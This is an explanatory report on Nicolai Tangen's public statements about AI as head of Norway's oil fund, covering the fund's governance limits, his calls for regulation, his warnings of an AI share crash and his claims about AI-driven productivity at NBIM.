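# Nicolai Tangen's public statements on AI as head of Norway's oil fund

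## Who Tangen is and what his words commit the fund to

Nicolai Tangen is a Norwegian investor and the chief executive of Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that manages the country's sovereign wealth fund. The fund is formally named the Government Pension Fund Global, but Norwegians call it the oil fund. The state pays its oil and gas revenue into the fund, and NBIM invests the money abroad, mostly in shares and bonds, so that later generations also benefit. Tangen has spoken often about artificial intelligence since 2023, in settings from parliamentary hearings to his own podcast. How much his statements matter depends partly on what he has the authority to decide.

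The fund is the largest of its kind in the world. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), a report by Norway's public broadcaster, NRK. That is about 2.3 trillion dollars, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). *The fund* (2017), a web page that Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) keeps up to date, lists stakes in about 7,100 companies and an average holding of 1.5 per cent of all the world's listed companies. In a 2025 white paper on the fund, the Norwegian government estimated that transfers from it would pay for about 24 per cent of that year's state budget. The fiscal rule limits such spending, over time, to the fund's expected real return of 3 per cent a year.

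Tangen founded the private investment management firm AKO Capital in 2005 and ran it until he took over NBIM in September 2020. In March 2025 the central bank's Executive Board gave him a second five-year term, which began on 1 September 2025 (Norges Bank, *Nicolai Tangen reappointed as CEO of NBIM for a second five-year term*, 2025).

### Who decides what

The Storting, Norway's parliament, passed the act that governs the fund, and it endorses the main choices about risk. The Ministry of Finance is formally responsible for the fund, writes the management mandate and sets the benchmark index, the list of shares and bonds that the fund must follow closely. Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the money under that mandate, and its Executive Board has delegated the daily work to NBIM. The board consists of the governor, two deputy governors and six outside members, all appointed by the government,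 according to the ministry's *Governance framework*. Tangen is not a member, but he reports to the board, attends its discussions of the fund and has the right to speak there.

Tangen's job description, published by Norges Bank Investment Management, makes him responsible for external communication about the management of the fund and allows him to sign agreements that legally bind the central bank. The governor, however, is responsible for strategic communication with political authorities about the fund. Tangen must take matters of principle or of major public interest to the Executive Board for decision. He must also stay out of the bank management's discussions of monetary policy and financial stability, so when he warns of a market crash, he is not passing on the central bank's assessment of financial stability.

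His job description arguably covers his calls for governments to regulate AI, because one of his duties is to help develop good international practice in responsible investment. But he would need the board's approval to turn a personal conviction about AI into a new principle for the fund.

### Why NBIM cannot simply sell expensive AI shares

Tangen has warned that AI shares may be overpriced, but he mostly can't respond by selling them, because the fund closely follows a benchmark index. The government wrote in its white paper that the index has historically explained more than 99 per cent of the fluctuations in the fund's return. The index is 70 per cent shares and 30 per cent bonds. According to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Benchmark index*, the share part covered 7,397 companies in 44 countries at the end of 2025, weighted by market value with some adjustment by country.

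When a chipmaker's share price doubles while other prices stand still, its weight in an index weighted by market value nearly doubles too. A fund that tracks the index then has more of its money in that company without having bought anything. To get back to the old weight, NBIM would have to hold less of the company than the index does, which is a bet that the company will do worse than the rest.

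NBIM may make such bets, but only small ones, because the ministry and the Executive Board limit how far the portfolio can stray from the index. A rough calculation illustrates how little room a fund of this size has. Technology makes up 32.2 per cent of the fund's shares, or around 5,300 billion kroner, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*, its account of the first half of 2026. If NBIM sold 300 billion of that, less than 6 per cent, and spread the money over the rest of the index, and technology shares then beat the others by 30 percentage points, the fund would trail its benchmark by 90 billion kroner, about 0.4 per cent of its value. If NBIM had sold half its technology shares instead, the shortfall would be about 790 billion kroner, or 3.5 per cent.

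For comparison, the fund's tracking error, which measures how much the gap between its return and the index's varies, was 0.38 percentage points over the twelve months to June 2026. In 2024, which was considered a disappointing year, the fund's return was 0.45 points below the index's. In *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, his opening statement at a parliamentary hearing, Tangen (2025) attributed the shortfall to property, a slightly low share of equities and holding fewer technology shares than the index. So NBIM has already held slightly less technology than its benchmark, and doing so lowered its relative return.

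The ministry's rebalancing rule doesn't solve the problem either. It applies when the equity share of the index has drifted more than 2 percentage points from 70 per cent at the end of a month. But it only governs the balance between shares and bonds, so NBIM would trim AI companies only along with its other shares.

Karin Thorburn, a finance professor at the Norwegian School of Economics, thinks the restriction is sensible. In the German broadcaster DW's *Norway wealth fund sounds alarm on AI stock market bubble* (2026), she says that the managers have "almost no room to deviate from the index or actively hedge", and that anyone who bets against the market is as likely to be wrong as right. The mandate also keeps NBIM from holding large amounts of cash. Javier Capape, a specialist on sovereign funds, says in the same article that he would not call the fund literally unhedged, since NBIM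 uses currency, interest-rate and equity derivatives.

NBIM also leaves some of its tracking-error limit unused. Three academics, Rob Bauer, Charlotte Christiansen and Trond Døskeland, reviewed its active management for the ministry when the fund was worth 12.2 trillion kroner, and called for an inquiry into why, the pensions magazine IPE reported. Tangen could probably reduce the fund's holdings of AI shares somewhat further. Given the sums above, it would be surprising if he could reduce them enough to shelter the fund from a crash. The fund's size also limits him because, as he reminded the committee, an investor this large can move a share's price just by trading it.

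The fund can own much less of the AI sector only if its index changes, and the ministry decides that with the Storting's endorsement. In the 2025 white paper, for example, the ministry chose to drop small companies in emerging markets, which cut the number of companies in the index by about 22 per cent but its market value by less than 1 per cent. Tangen prepares the advice that the Executive Board gives the ministry on such changes. In September 2026, Norges Bank Investment Management published one such letter of advice on its website, *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026), about geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index. Concentration risk is the danger that a few companies come to dominate a portfolio.

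Tangen defends the arrangement. In the 2025 hearing, he compared it to Odysseus tying himself to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

### How the fund influences companies

NBIM must own most large companies whatever Tangen thinks of them, so it tries to influence how they behave. It publishes its expectations of companies, addressed to their boards, on subjects such as climate, human rights and children's rights. It also publishes position papers and shorter views, including the 2023 AI view. Its staff use these documents as a starting point in company dialogue, the meetings and letters in which the fund speaks as a shareholder. They held 2,058 company meetings in the first half of 2026 and raised governance or sustainability in 43 per cent of them.

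Voting is the more forceful tool, and NBIM voted at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the same six months. In his statement at the previous year's hearing, *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, Tangen (2024) called voting possibly the fund's most important means of influence. He added that NBIM now announces its votes in advance, and that analyses suggest this has tripled its voting power because other investors follow. Even if that is right, the fund's average stake of 1.5 per cent would sway only 4.5 per cent of the votes, so NBIM can embarrass a board or tip a close vote but can rarely win one alone.

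Under his job description, Tangen exercises these ownership rights on the fund's behalf, within principles that the Executive Board sets. He therefore runs the fund's dialogue with companies and its voting. In practice he also runs risk-based divestments, in which NBIM sells its shares in a company because it judges the financial risk too high. NBIM made 86 of these divestments in 2023.

Tangen has never controlled exclusion on ethical grounds. Until November 2025, an independent Council on Ethics recommended which companies the fund should drop, and the Executive Board decided. The Storting voted that month to suspend new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules, IPE reported. Under the Ministry of Finance's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), the council only informs the bank about companies of concern, and the bank uses the information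 in its ownership work. The bank can still revoke old exclusions. The criteria in the guidelines don't mention AI, but an AI company could presumably fall under those on human rights violations, weapons sales to states at war, or other particularly serious breaches of ethical norms.

This may change to give the bank more say. A government committee delivered its review on 15 October 2026. It wants the Council on Ethics to keep assessing companies but stop recommending what to do about them, according to the Norwegian School of Economics article *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). Norges Bank would instead choose between engagement and exclusion, and would normally try engagement first. The proposal still has to go through public consultation and the Storting, on the timetable the council gives in *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*.

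### Which statements carry weight

None of Tangen's public statements obliges NBIM to buy or sell shares. No rule ranks them, but they differ in how carefully he and his staff prepare them and in who can hold him to them afterwards. By those measures, testimony to parliament ranks first, followed by documents he signs for NBIM, prepared speeches, press interviews and, last, the questions he puts to podcast guests.

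Tangen's testimony to the Storting's finance committee ranks highest because the listeners represent the fund's owner and will see him again. He speaks after the governor of Norges Bank, which publishes his text. In 2023 he promised the committee that the fund would overtake its Canadian rivals in an international ranking of transparency. He reported in 2024 that it had done so, and in 2025 that it had received a full score. A promise he reports back on is about as close to a binding commitment as his public speaking gets. His forecasts are less of a commitment, even before the committee. In 2025 he told it that a breakdown of world trade could reduce the fund's value by 35 per cent or more, but added that the estimate was "by no means science".

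A signed document lacks that audience but lasts longer, and other people can use it. Tangen gave the committee an example from outside AI. In 2017 NBIM published a position paper on how companies should pay chief executives, and Amazon cited it three times in its 2023 annual report, saying it had used the principles in developing its own pay system. The citations show a large company treating the paper as the shareholder's settled view, though they don't prove that anyone's pay changed.

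Tangen also prepares his speeches, and NBIM publishes some of them, but he writes them to keep an audience's attention. In August 2026 he said at Arendalsuka, Norway's yearly political gathering, that the fund was "fairly likely" to disappear over time (IPE, 2026). He meant the speech as an exercise in mental preparedness and announced no change in how NBIM invests. He also told the audience that his job was simply to earn as much money as possible for the fund, which leaves out much of his actual job description.

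Tangen's interview remarks commit the fund to less than its published views do. In its 2023 view on AI, NBIM asks company boards to take responsibility for how their companies use AI. NBIM's staff can raise that request in a meeting, and a director who ignores it knows what the shareholder wanted. In November 2026, Tangen described himself to *The New Yorker* as the most powerful person you have never heard of. No director has to act on that remark. The Oslo politician Eivind Trædal cited it in a critical commentary, *Hva mener Nicolai Tangen egentlig om klimaendringer?* (Trædal, 2026), and argued that Norway gains little from such a high-profile fund chief when the fund doesn't depend on him to pick shares or make deals. He also complained that Tangen brought up the Little Ice Age when the magazine asked whether he believed in man-made climate change. That answer did not change NBIM's published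 expectations on climate, though someone who read only the interview might misjudge what they contain.

Tangen's questions on *In Good Company*, the podcast in which he interviews business leaders and thinkers, commit the fund to less than any of his other public statements. An interviewer may raise a view he doesn't hold to get a better answer, and the guests give their own views.

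## Two kinds of AI risk: harm to people and loss to the fund

Tangen usually warns about one of two dangers from AI. AI systems may harm people, for instance by deceiving or discriminating against them, and he has asked governments and company boards to prevent that. A crash in AI shares may also cost the fund much of its value, and he mainly asks Norwegians to be prepared for that. He talked mostly about harm to people in 2023 but has talked mostly about losses to the fund since 2024.

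### The 2023 call for regulation

On 28 April 2023 the *Financial Times* published an interview in which Tangen called on governments to regulate AI faster. He said he was "not seeing a pipeline of regulation coming yet". The remark fits the United States better than Europe, since the European Union was already drafting its AI rules. Reuters reporter Dugar relayed Tangen's call the same day, and Today in the Markets reposted the interview as *Norway’s $1.4tn wealth fund calls for state regulation of AI*.

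The American Chamber of Commerce in Norway also has the opening of the Financial Times article on its website, but dates it 13 June 2026, which could mislead readers into thinking Tangen renewed his call three years later. The article values the fund at 1.4 trillion dollars, which was right in 2023 but is far too low for 2026.

Tangen promised in the interview that the fund would publish standards for companies in August. NBIM published the 2023 AI view on 15 August, according to The Star's *Norway sovereign wealth fund warns of AI risks*. In the AI view, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho, NBIM's chief governance and compliance officer, hold the board of directors accountable for how a company develops and uses AI. They want boards to have expertise in proportion to the company's exposure, and to oversee AI policies that follow the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

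Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, and how those systems "align with human values and intent". They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI or with synthetic content, and offer a remedy to people affected by AI decisions. The two ask companies to work out what happens if a system fails, keep effective human oversight, and put extra controls on systems that could do particularly severe harm. They also want outsiders to verify and regularly audit AI systems. Governments should produce "comprehensive and cohesive" regulation, and the two note that many experts favour an international oversight body.

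The view sets no thresholds or deadlines, and no penalty for a company that ignores it. A few weeks later, Tangen said in an interview that boards were "absolutely not on top of this" and that the fund could vote against those that did nothing. Slashdot's *Norway's Oil Fund Is Sending a Message To Companies on AI* (2023) excerpts the interview, in which he also compared AI to a rocket on its way into space, exciting but scary. "We hope we're in Apollo 11, not Challenger," he said. Apollo 11 brought its crew home from the Moon, while the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

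NBIM published a separate document on 16 August, the day after the AI view, setting out what it expects of companies on consumers' interests. The two are easy to confuse because much of the consumer document is also about AI, and in both NBIM demands that companies explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems. In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms*, Smith Ihenacho gives the example of someone who wants to know why an algorithm refused them a loan. Reuters also reported that the fund would focus its talks with firms about responsible AI on health care, finance and large technology companies. That week Smith Ihenacho and Tangen presented the AI view at Arendalsuka, in a debate with a researcher and a director of the Norwegian Consumer Council, among others (Norges Bank Investment Management's *Panel discussion* (2023)).

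### Why a shareholder would want rules

The case for regulation in the AI view is a financial one. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho write that the fund will benefit from regulation through the companies it owns. Their reasoning, with the missing steps filled in, seems to go like this:

- The fund owns a slice of nearly every large listed company.
- When one company's AI does harm, other companies bear part of the cost. If AI makes fraud cheaper, for example, banks have to refund the victims.
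- The company that caused the harm can ignore those costs, but the fund can't, because it owns the banks too.
- Common rules make such harm rarer, and they settle who is liable, so companies can plan.
- So regulation serves the fund, even if it costs some AI developers part of their profits.

The fund gains whenever AI rules save its other companies more than they cost the AI companies. But many of the harms in the AI view, such as loss of privacy, fall on people and may never affect a share price. Suppose a rule costs AI developers 100 kroner, saves other listed companies 60 and spares the public harm worth 80. Society is 40 kroner better off, but a fund that owns the same share of every company loses money. The financial argument for regulation therefore supports rules against fraud or cyberattacks better than it supports rules on privacy, which the fund would have to defend on ethical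 grounds.

Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing*, on the portfolio at the end of 2024, lists "regulatory interventions" among the things that could keep AI investments from making a profit and so bring share prices down. The fund could therefore lose money from the regulation that Tangen asked for, even if that regulation protects people. This doesn't refute the 2023 view, since rules that companies can see coming are less likely to shock the market than sudden ones.

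### Has he changed his mind about regulation?

A year after the call for rules, Tangen sounded less keen on them. In April 2024 he told the *Financial Times* that America had a lot of AI and no regulation, while Europe had no AI and a lot of regulation. He introduced the comparison with "I'm not saying it's good" (Pringle, 2024, *‘Americans just work harder’ than Europeans*). That October he repeated it without the qualifier, saying that "in Europe, you have little AI and lots of regulation" (Hogg, 2024, *AI stock boom has created a ‘risk we’ve never seen before’*). In another *Financial Times* interview, after the middle of 2025, he suggested that too much regulation could hold back European growth, according to Bloomingbit's summary, *The world's largest sovereign wealth fund 'AI optimism'*.

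These remarks are compatible with the 2023 view, since one can want common safety standards and clear liability and still think Europe has too many rules, or the wrong ones. But Tangen doesn't draw that distinction in any of the three interviews, and he doesn't name a European rule he would drop. His emphasis has clearly moved from the lack of regulation to its drawbacks, though he has not withdrawn his call for regulation.

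The comparison is a weak argument against European rules, because Europe had few large technology companies well before the EU began drafting its AI rules. In April 2024, Tangen himself gave other reasons for this, saying that Europeans are less ambitious and that their business culture doesn't forgive bankruptcy.

### Loss of control and the calls to slow down

News searches in English and Norwegian found no statements by Tangen outside the podcast about humans losing control of AI, about extinction, or about the 2026 calls to slow AI development. He may have made comments that these searches missed.

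Silence from Tangen on the warnings about losing control of AI would be notable, given who made them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers must slow down or humanity could lose control of the technology. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, and more than 1,000 AI employees had signed a similar appeal in July (Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-topp dypt bekymret*). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to the warnings by arguing that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)).

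Tangen came nearest to the subject with a joke in his April 2024 testimony, when he quoted his hairdresser, who wasn't afraid of machines taking over because no machine could talk as much as she did. When Fortune (2024) asked him that June which long-term trend worried him most, he named the fragmentation of the world and Europe's slow growth, and called AI "hugely exciting". In August 2026, when he named events that would make the fund worthless, he listed nuclear war and biological terrorism but not AI.

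His testimony in May 2026 was more urgent. Tangen called AI the most important development in the world and said the chief executives he meets speak of a "red alert". He then discussed productivity, cybersecurity and investment returns, so he seems to have meant the speed of change rather than a catastrophe.

### Warnings about a few large companies

Tangen's warnings about financial loss were at first about concentration risk. In April 2024 he told the Storting's finance committee that seven American companies made up 12 per cent of the benchmark index. In October he called the concentration "absolutely worrying" on the *Financial Times* podcast *Unhedged*. He also explained there that the companies depend on each other. ASML makes the machines that make the chips, Nvidia designs many of the chips, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft buy them, so trouble at one could spread to the rest.

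At Davos in January 2025, Tangen said doing the opposite of everybody else would mean selling US technology shares. Fortune's headline presented this as a recommendation to sell, which the fund could not follow. In the interview after mid-2025, he saw signs of a bubble but thought it might not be a bad one, because the money would pay for technology that makes economies more productive. By March 2026 he was worried about high valuations and uncertain AI profits (The Star's *Norway’s giant fund sounds a warning on Iran* (2026)).

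In May 2026 he told the committee that the ten largest companies, seven of them US technology firms, made up 21.3 per cent of the fund's equity investments at the end of 2025. The 12 per cent figure from 2024 isn't directly comparable because it covered seven companies and the index. He also reported that the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from the seven largest US technology companies. That is about 7.6 per cent of the fund's total value at the end of 2025, so a more cautious portfolio would have given up substantial returns.

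Tangen declined to tell the committee whether AI shares were in a bubble. Three months later, at Arendalsuka, he spoke of what would happen "if the AI bubble bursts".

### The sum in the August 2026 speech

Tangen (2026), in *The Finance Speech*, asked his audience on 11 August to imagine a crash like the one that began in 1929. He described how it might start: AI shares collapse while a trade war between the United States and China escalates, and businesses and households cut their debt and spending at the same time. He assumed that shares would lose at least 80 per cent of their value. The sum is simple:

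- The fund is worth 22,000 billion kroner, of which 70 per cent, or 15,400 billion, is in shares.
- An 80 per cent fall wipes out 12,320 billion and leaves 9,680 billion.
- The fiscal rule allows the government to spend 3 per cent of that, about 290 billion a year.

Tangen compared the 290 billion, which is a ceiling, with actual spending of 579 billion in this year's budget, which gives a drop of half. Three per cent of 22,000 billion is 660 billion, so the ceiling would fall by 370 billion, or 56 per cent.

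He also left the value of the bonds unchanged. If bonds fell by 15 per cent, the fund would end up at about 8,700 billion, and if they rose by 10 per cent, at about 10,300 billion. The rebalancing rule could matter more, because it makes NBIM buy shares as they fall. If NBIM kept topping up its shares to 70 per cent of the fund throughout the fall, and bonds held their value, only about 7,100 billion would be left, but the fund would own more shares when the recovery came.

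The fund would disappear only if politicians kept spending after the crash. Taking 579 billion a year out of a fund of 9,680 billion is a 6 per cent withdrawal, twice the expected real return of 3 per cent. At that return and with no new oil money, the fund would run out in about 24 years. Tangen didn't do this calculation, but he asked how long Norway could keep a fund for future generations if markets fell and the state overspent for a decade.

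Tangen said that a new depression is less likely now because central banks have tools, such as emergency lending, that they lacked in 1929, but he would not rule one out. The sum is best read as an illustration of what an extreme fall would do to the budget. It does not estimate how far AI shares are likely to drop, or show how that drop would become an 80 per cent fall in all shares. On the second point, he told the news agency NTB only that AI companies are now too large a part of the market to fall alone (Digi.no's *Tangen*).

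### Where 18, 29 and 35 per cent come from

Norges Bank Investment Management's own estimates are milder. Each year its analysts describe a few adverse scenarios, translate them into changes in variables such as dividend growth and interest rates, and calculate how those changes would affect the current portfolio. The table shows the results for an AI crash and a breakdown of world trade, from the 2024 report and from *Stress testing* for the end of 2025.

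| Scenario | Portfolio at end of | Shares | Bonds | Whole fund | Loss (billion kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI correction | 2024 | −29% | +9% | −18% | 3,550 |
| AI correction | 2025 | −53% | +10% | −35% | 7,439 |
| Fragmented world | 2024 | −47% | −4% | −35% | 6,938 |
| Fragmented world | 2025 | −49% | −5% | −37% | 7,799 |

Press accounts have quoted different figures from this table. AsianInvestor gave 29 per cent, which is the fall in shares alone in the older AI scenario, where the whole fund loses 18 per cent. *Er det helt krise om KI-bobla sprekker?* (Meese, 2026) gave 35 per cent, which is the fall in the whole fund in the newer one. Tangen also gave the finance committee a figure of 35 per cent in May 2025, but that came from the "fragmented world" scenario in the 2024 report. At that time, NBIM's estimate for an AI crash was only about half as large.

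The AI estimate doubled in a year largely because the analysts chose to assume a harsher scenario. The fund's shares had grown by only about 8 per cent, which accounts for roughly 300 billion of the 3,900 billion increase in the loss on shares. The harsher scenario accounts for the rest. In the 2024 version, growth expectations for AI companies fall back to where they were before the boom. In the 2025 version, the damage spreads to the wider market as people feel poorer and funding becomes scarce. The analysts justify the change by the growth in AI spending and in market concentration, which is reasonable.

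The analysts pick the scenarios partly for their severity and describe them as relatively unlikely. For comparison, they calculate that a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis would reduce the current fund's value by about 30 per cent.

### Why Norges Bank accepts the risk

The usual reply to Tangen's warnings is that the fund can do little about them. Bonds would offset only a small part of the losses in an AI crash. In the AI scenario of NBIM's 2025 report, they gain 582 billion kroner because NBIM expects central banks to cut interest rates, while shares lose 7,888 billion. In the report's other three scenarios, both bonds and shares lose value.

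NBIM also can't easily avoid new AI companies. Before the stock market listing of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, Tangen said the fund would probably buy some of its shares because it follows the indices, and that it might make or lose money on them (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Nicolai Tangen*). Audun Myhra Bergwitz, an adviser at the campaign group Attac, wanted the fund to think hard before buying into such companies (Gullestad (2026), in *Varsler at KI-bobla vil sprekke*). Two days later the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, answered that the fund has to take part in both the ups and the downs (Nag and Gjerde (2026), in *Frykter ikke boblesprekk*).

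The ministry could still change the index, for example by capping each company's weight. In Norges Bank's September 2026 letter of advice, *Geopolitical risk and concentration risk in the equity index*, Governor Ida Wolden Bache and Tangen advise against caps "at this time". A cap on the technology sector would miss companies in other sectors whose prices also depend on AI. A cap on single companies would stop working if a company split in two, even though the fund's exposure would stay the same. Bache and Tangen conclude that the risk "must be accepted as a feature of a market-weighted index".

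They also argue that caps have cost money in the past. In the appendix from Norges Bank, an index without caps returned 8.80 per cent a year from 1994 to June 2026, and one that capped each company at 1 per cent returned 8.71. The cap cost little, but it also barely reduced fluctuations. The test probably makes caps look worse than they would after an AI crash, because it ends after a long period in which the largest companies did very well.

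Over the last 50 years, US shares did about as well on average in the decade after high market concentration as after low concentration. But in the worst decades, shares trailed the risk-free rate by 5.5 per cent a year after high concentration and beat it by 2.6 per cent a year after low concentration. Concentration in that market peaked only twice, in the late 1960s and around 2000, so one can't conclude much from these figures.

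Bache and Tangen see one possible way to spread the risk, which is to put more of the fund into unlisted assets, but that would take years and need broad political support. Meanwhile, they write, publishing stress tests and talking openly about risk help people understand that large falls may come, and make it easier to stick to the strategy when they do. Tangen's August speech fits that purpose. If Norwegians expect the fund to lose a third of its value at some point, their politicians may be less tempted to sell shares when prices are lowest.

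## Productivity, compulsory AI use and jobs

Tangen thinks AI shares could crash, but he doesn't doubt that the technology works. Since 2023 he has argued that AI makes organisations much more productive and that leaders have to force people to use it. He requires his own staff to use it, so NBIM's results partly test his claim.

### From advice to orders

In June 2023 Tangen advised executives to use AI. "You need to force yourself," he told Fortune, adding that older leaders should get younger colleagues to help them. His target for NBIM was a 10 per cent increase in productivity within twelve months, according to Thier (2023) in *The CEO who manages one of the world’s biggest sovereign wealth funds*.

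Two months later, while presenting what the fund expects of companies on consumers' interests, he told Reuters that a company that would not engage with AI "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons". In the same interview he called for AI to be "used in the right way". The Cyprus Mail repeated the insult in a 2026 report on AI at the fund but left out the qualification.

In May 2025 Tangen told Fortune's Peter Vanham, "People don't like change. You need to force them." He had asked Vanham for a second conversation specifically about AI. He said he had never seen companies pull 20 per cent ahead of their competitors in a year, and gave the example of SAP, the German software company that had recently become Europe's most valuable company. SAP's ranking is weak evidence for this, because a company can rise when investors become more optimistic about it or more pessimistic about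 its rivals, whatever AI has done for its output.

The same month, he told Bloomberg that people who resisted AI would never be promoted and might not be hired, according to Argaam's *Norway Wealth Fund CEO* (2025). At Arendalsuka that August, he compared himself to a wasp that keeps irritating the staff, according to Top1000funds' *Attacking on all sides*. By then, NBIM had made AI training mandatory, in 30-minute modules, and had trained 40 "AI ambassadors" to help their colleagues.

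In June 2026 he extended the demand to the chief executives of other companies. The Danish business daily Børsen interviewed him at length, and Karlsson (2026), in *Han leder Norges stenrige oliefond*, sums up his message to boards as telling them to fire a chief executive who doesn't understand AI. Computerworld's *Hvis CEO'en ikke har forstået AI, er bestyrelsen nødt til at reagere* (2026) quotes him as saying, in Danish, that a company has to get a new chief executive if the current one hasn't understood the possibilities of the technology.

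This test is harsher than anything in the 2023 AI view, which asks boards for expertise in proportion to the company's exposure to AI. By that standard, the head of a cement maker could know less about AI than the head of a bank. The new test also seems hard to apply. A board can check whether a chief executive has a plan for AI, but it may take years to find out whether the plan was based on any understanding of AI.

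### What NBIM does with AI

Trading is the AI use with the clearest financial purpose. The fund has to trade a lot because companies enter and leave its benchmark index and because dividends and oil money keep arriving. Tangen told the Storting's finance committee in May 2025 that this trading had come to around 800 billion kroner in 2024. Because the fund's own trades move prices, NBIM started a pilot project in August 2023 that uses AI, among other things, to anticipate changes in the index and predict which shares the fund will trade heavily.

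Knowing this in advance lets the traders spread a large purchase over more days and avoid trades that another part of the fund would soon reverse. Suppose one portfolio wants to sell 100 million kroner of a company's shares on Monday, and another will have to buy 80 million kroner of the same shares on Thursday. If the model predicts the second order, NBIM can match the two internally and sell only 20 million in the market. Sumer Dewan, NBIM's co-head of equity trading, describes such internal matching as free in Top1000funds' *How NBIM spots portfolio managers’ biases using AI*. The fund makes about 49 million transactions a year, so even tiny savings per transaction add up.

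In 2025 Tangen said NBIM also used AI to gather company news in more than 16 languages and sort it for signs of irresponsible behaviour, and that an overview which used to take days now took ten minutes. Semafor's *Norway’s sovereign wealth fund turns to AI* (2025) described this as "compiling reports in 16 languages", which is a different task. A newer system, nicknamed the "bad apples project", uses news, government filings and local media to screen about 7,000 companies for risks such as supply-chain trouble. *Harnessing AI to help run Norway's US$2 trillion sovereign wealth fund* (King, 2026) also describes a tool that drafts agendas for company meetings from old notes and recent news.

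The Cyprus Mail reports that about half of the fund's staff write their own tools with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Many of them are not programmers. They use the tools mostly to collect information, and sometimes to rehearse, for instance by simulating a contract negotiation.

Another system, the Investment Simulator, scores portfolio managers on their past orders, for example on whether they hold losing shares for too long. By the end of 2025 it supported decisions in 159 equity portfolios, according to the *Strategy 25 close out report*, Norges Bank Investment Management's review of 2023 to 2025.

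### Which decisions stay with people

People still decide what the fund invests in. AI models generate signals for those decisions, and the bad-apples system passes its warnings to human analysts, who investigate further. Tangen told Reuters that some investment firms have automated their investment decisions but that NBIM has not, because it is a long-term investor, not a high-frequency trader. The Cyprus Mail names one exception, the analysis of when to trade.

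Stian Kirkeberg, NBIM's head of machine learning and AI, said at a seminar that AI agents would at some stage make limited decisions while people monitored them, but that the tools still made too many errors for this. DK Havenergi's *Norwegian oil fund will let AI make investment decisions in the future* (2026) dates the announcement to 24 March 2026. No one at the seminar said when agents would start making these decisions.

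Tangen has another reason to be careful about letting models decide. In the Børsen interview he predicted that automated trading would cause much larger price swings, and that investors who dared to go against the crowd would win. If many investors let similar models decide, a fund that did the same would presumably be part of the crowd. Tangen is modest about his forecasts in general. In his foreword to the 2025 annual report of Norges Bank Investment Management, he wrote that 80 per cent of what he and his friends had predicted for the year turned out wrong.

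### A 20 per cent gain, by the staff's own estimate

In May 2026, Tangen told the finance committee that NBIM had reached its target of a productivity gain of over 20 per cent. He said the figure came from an internal survey in which employees report on their own usage, and the close-out report likewise describes the gains as "self-reported". pb.pl's *Szef największego funduszu świata o rewolucji AI* (2026), a Polish version of the Børsen interview, says that AI raised the fund's productivity by 20 per cent, without mentioning that this was self-reported.

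It isn't clear what period the 20 per cent gain covers. Tangen had earlier cited internal polls showing a 15 per cent gain, according to Semafor. In August 2025 he spoke of a 20 per cent goal and hoped that NBIM would be almost 50 per cent more effective in two years. Two successive gains of 20 per cent make 44 per cent, so he may have meant 20 per cent a year. But the close-out report gives "exceeding 20 percent" as the result of a three-year effort. If the 20 per cent came on top of the earlier 15, the total would be 38 per cent. If it included the 15, staff had become only slightly more productive since the earlier polls.

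It also matters whether the employees estimated time saved or added output, because someone who does the same work in 20 per cent less time produces 25 per cent more per hour. Neither figure includes quality, which Tangen stresses when he says that his staff make better decisions.

For 680 employees, a 20 per cent gain in output is equivalent to adding 136 employees. The meeting tool could account for only a small part of that. King reports that portfolio managers hold about 3,200 company meetings a year and typically prepare for three hours. If one manager prepares for each meeting, that is 9,600 hours a year, or five to six full-time jobs. Even a tool that did all of the preparation would free less than 1 per cent of the staff's time, so the 20 per cent must come from many such uses.

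Tangen told the committee that "we meet more companies", and NBIM held 2,058 meetings in the first half of 2026, 31 per cent more than the average of about 1,570 per half-year from 2023 to 2025. The rise may partly reflect the season, and NBIM's workforce had also grown by 19 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Management costs fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hundredths of a per cent of the fund between 2022 and 2025, but this is weaker evidence of higher productivity, because the fund grew by 71 per cent and costs in kroner rose.

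### How far can people judge their own gains?

There is good reason to distrust self-reports of how much time AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at the evaluation group METR, reports a randomised trial with 16 programmers and 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

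The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about AI today. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that programmers from the first trial now worked about 18 per cent faster with AI, with a wide margin of error. METR thought this estimate was probably too low, because many programmers refused to do some tasks without AI. The first trial is still relevant to NBIM because it found a gap of almost 40 percentage points between the effect people believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect.

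For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked the answers to official records. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time on average, but the records showed no measurable effect on their pay or hours. The study covered 2023 and 2024, when the tools were weaker and employers often did little to encourage their use, so NBIM's actual gain could be several times larger. But people can save time without their employer producing more, and a survey about time saved would not detect this.

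AI has produced measured gains in some jobs. Thier cites a study from MIT and Stanford in which customer support agents solved 14 per cent more problems per hour with an AI assistant than without one. The least experienced agents gained the most. An NBIM lawyer who can now write a small program may resemble those beginners more than the experts METR studied. The survey could even understate that lawyer's gain, since the lawyer couldn't do the task before and has no earlier working time to compare with.

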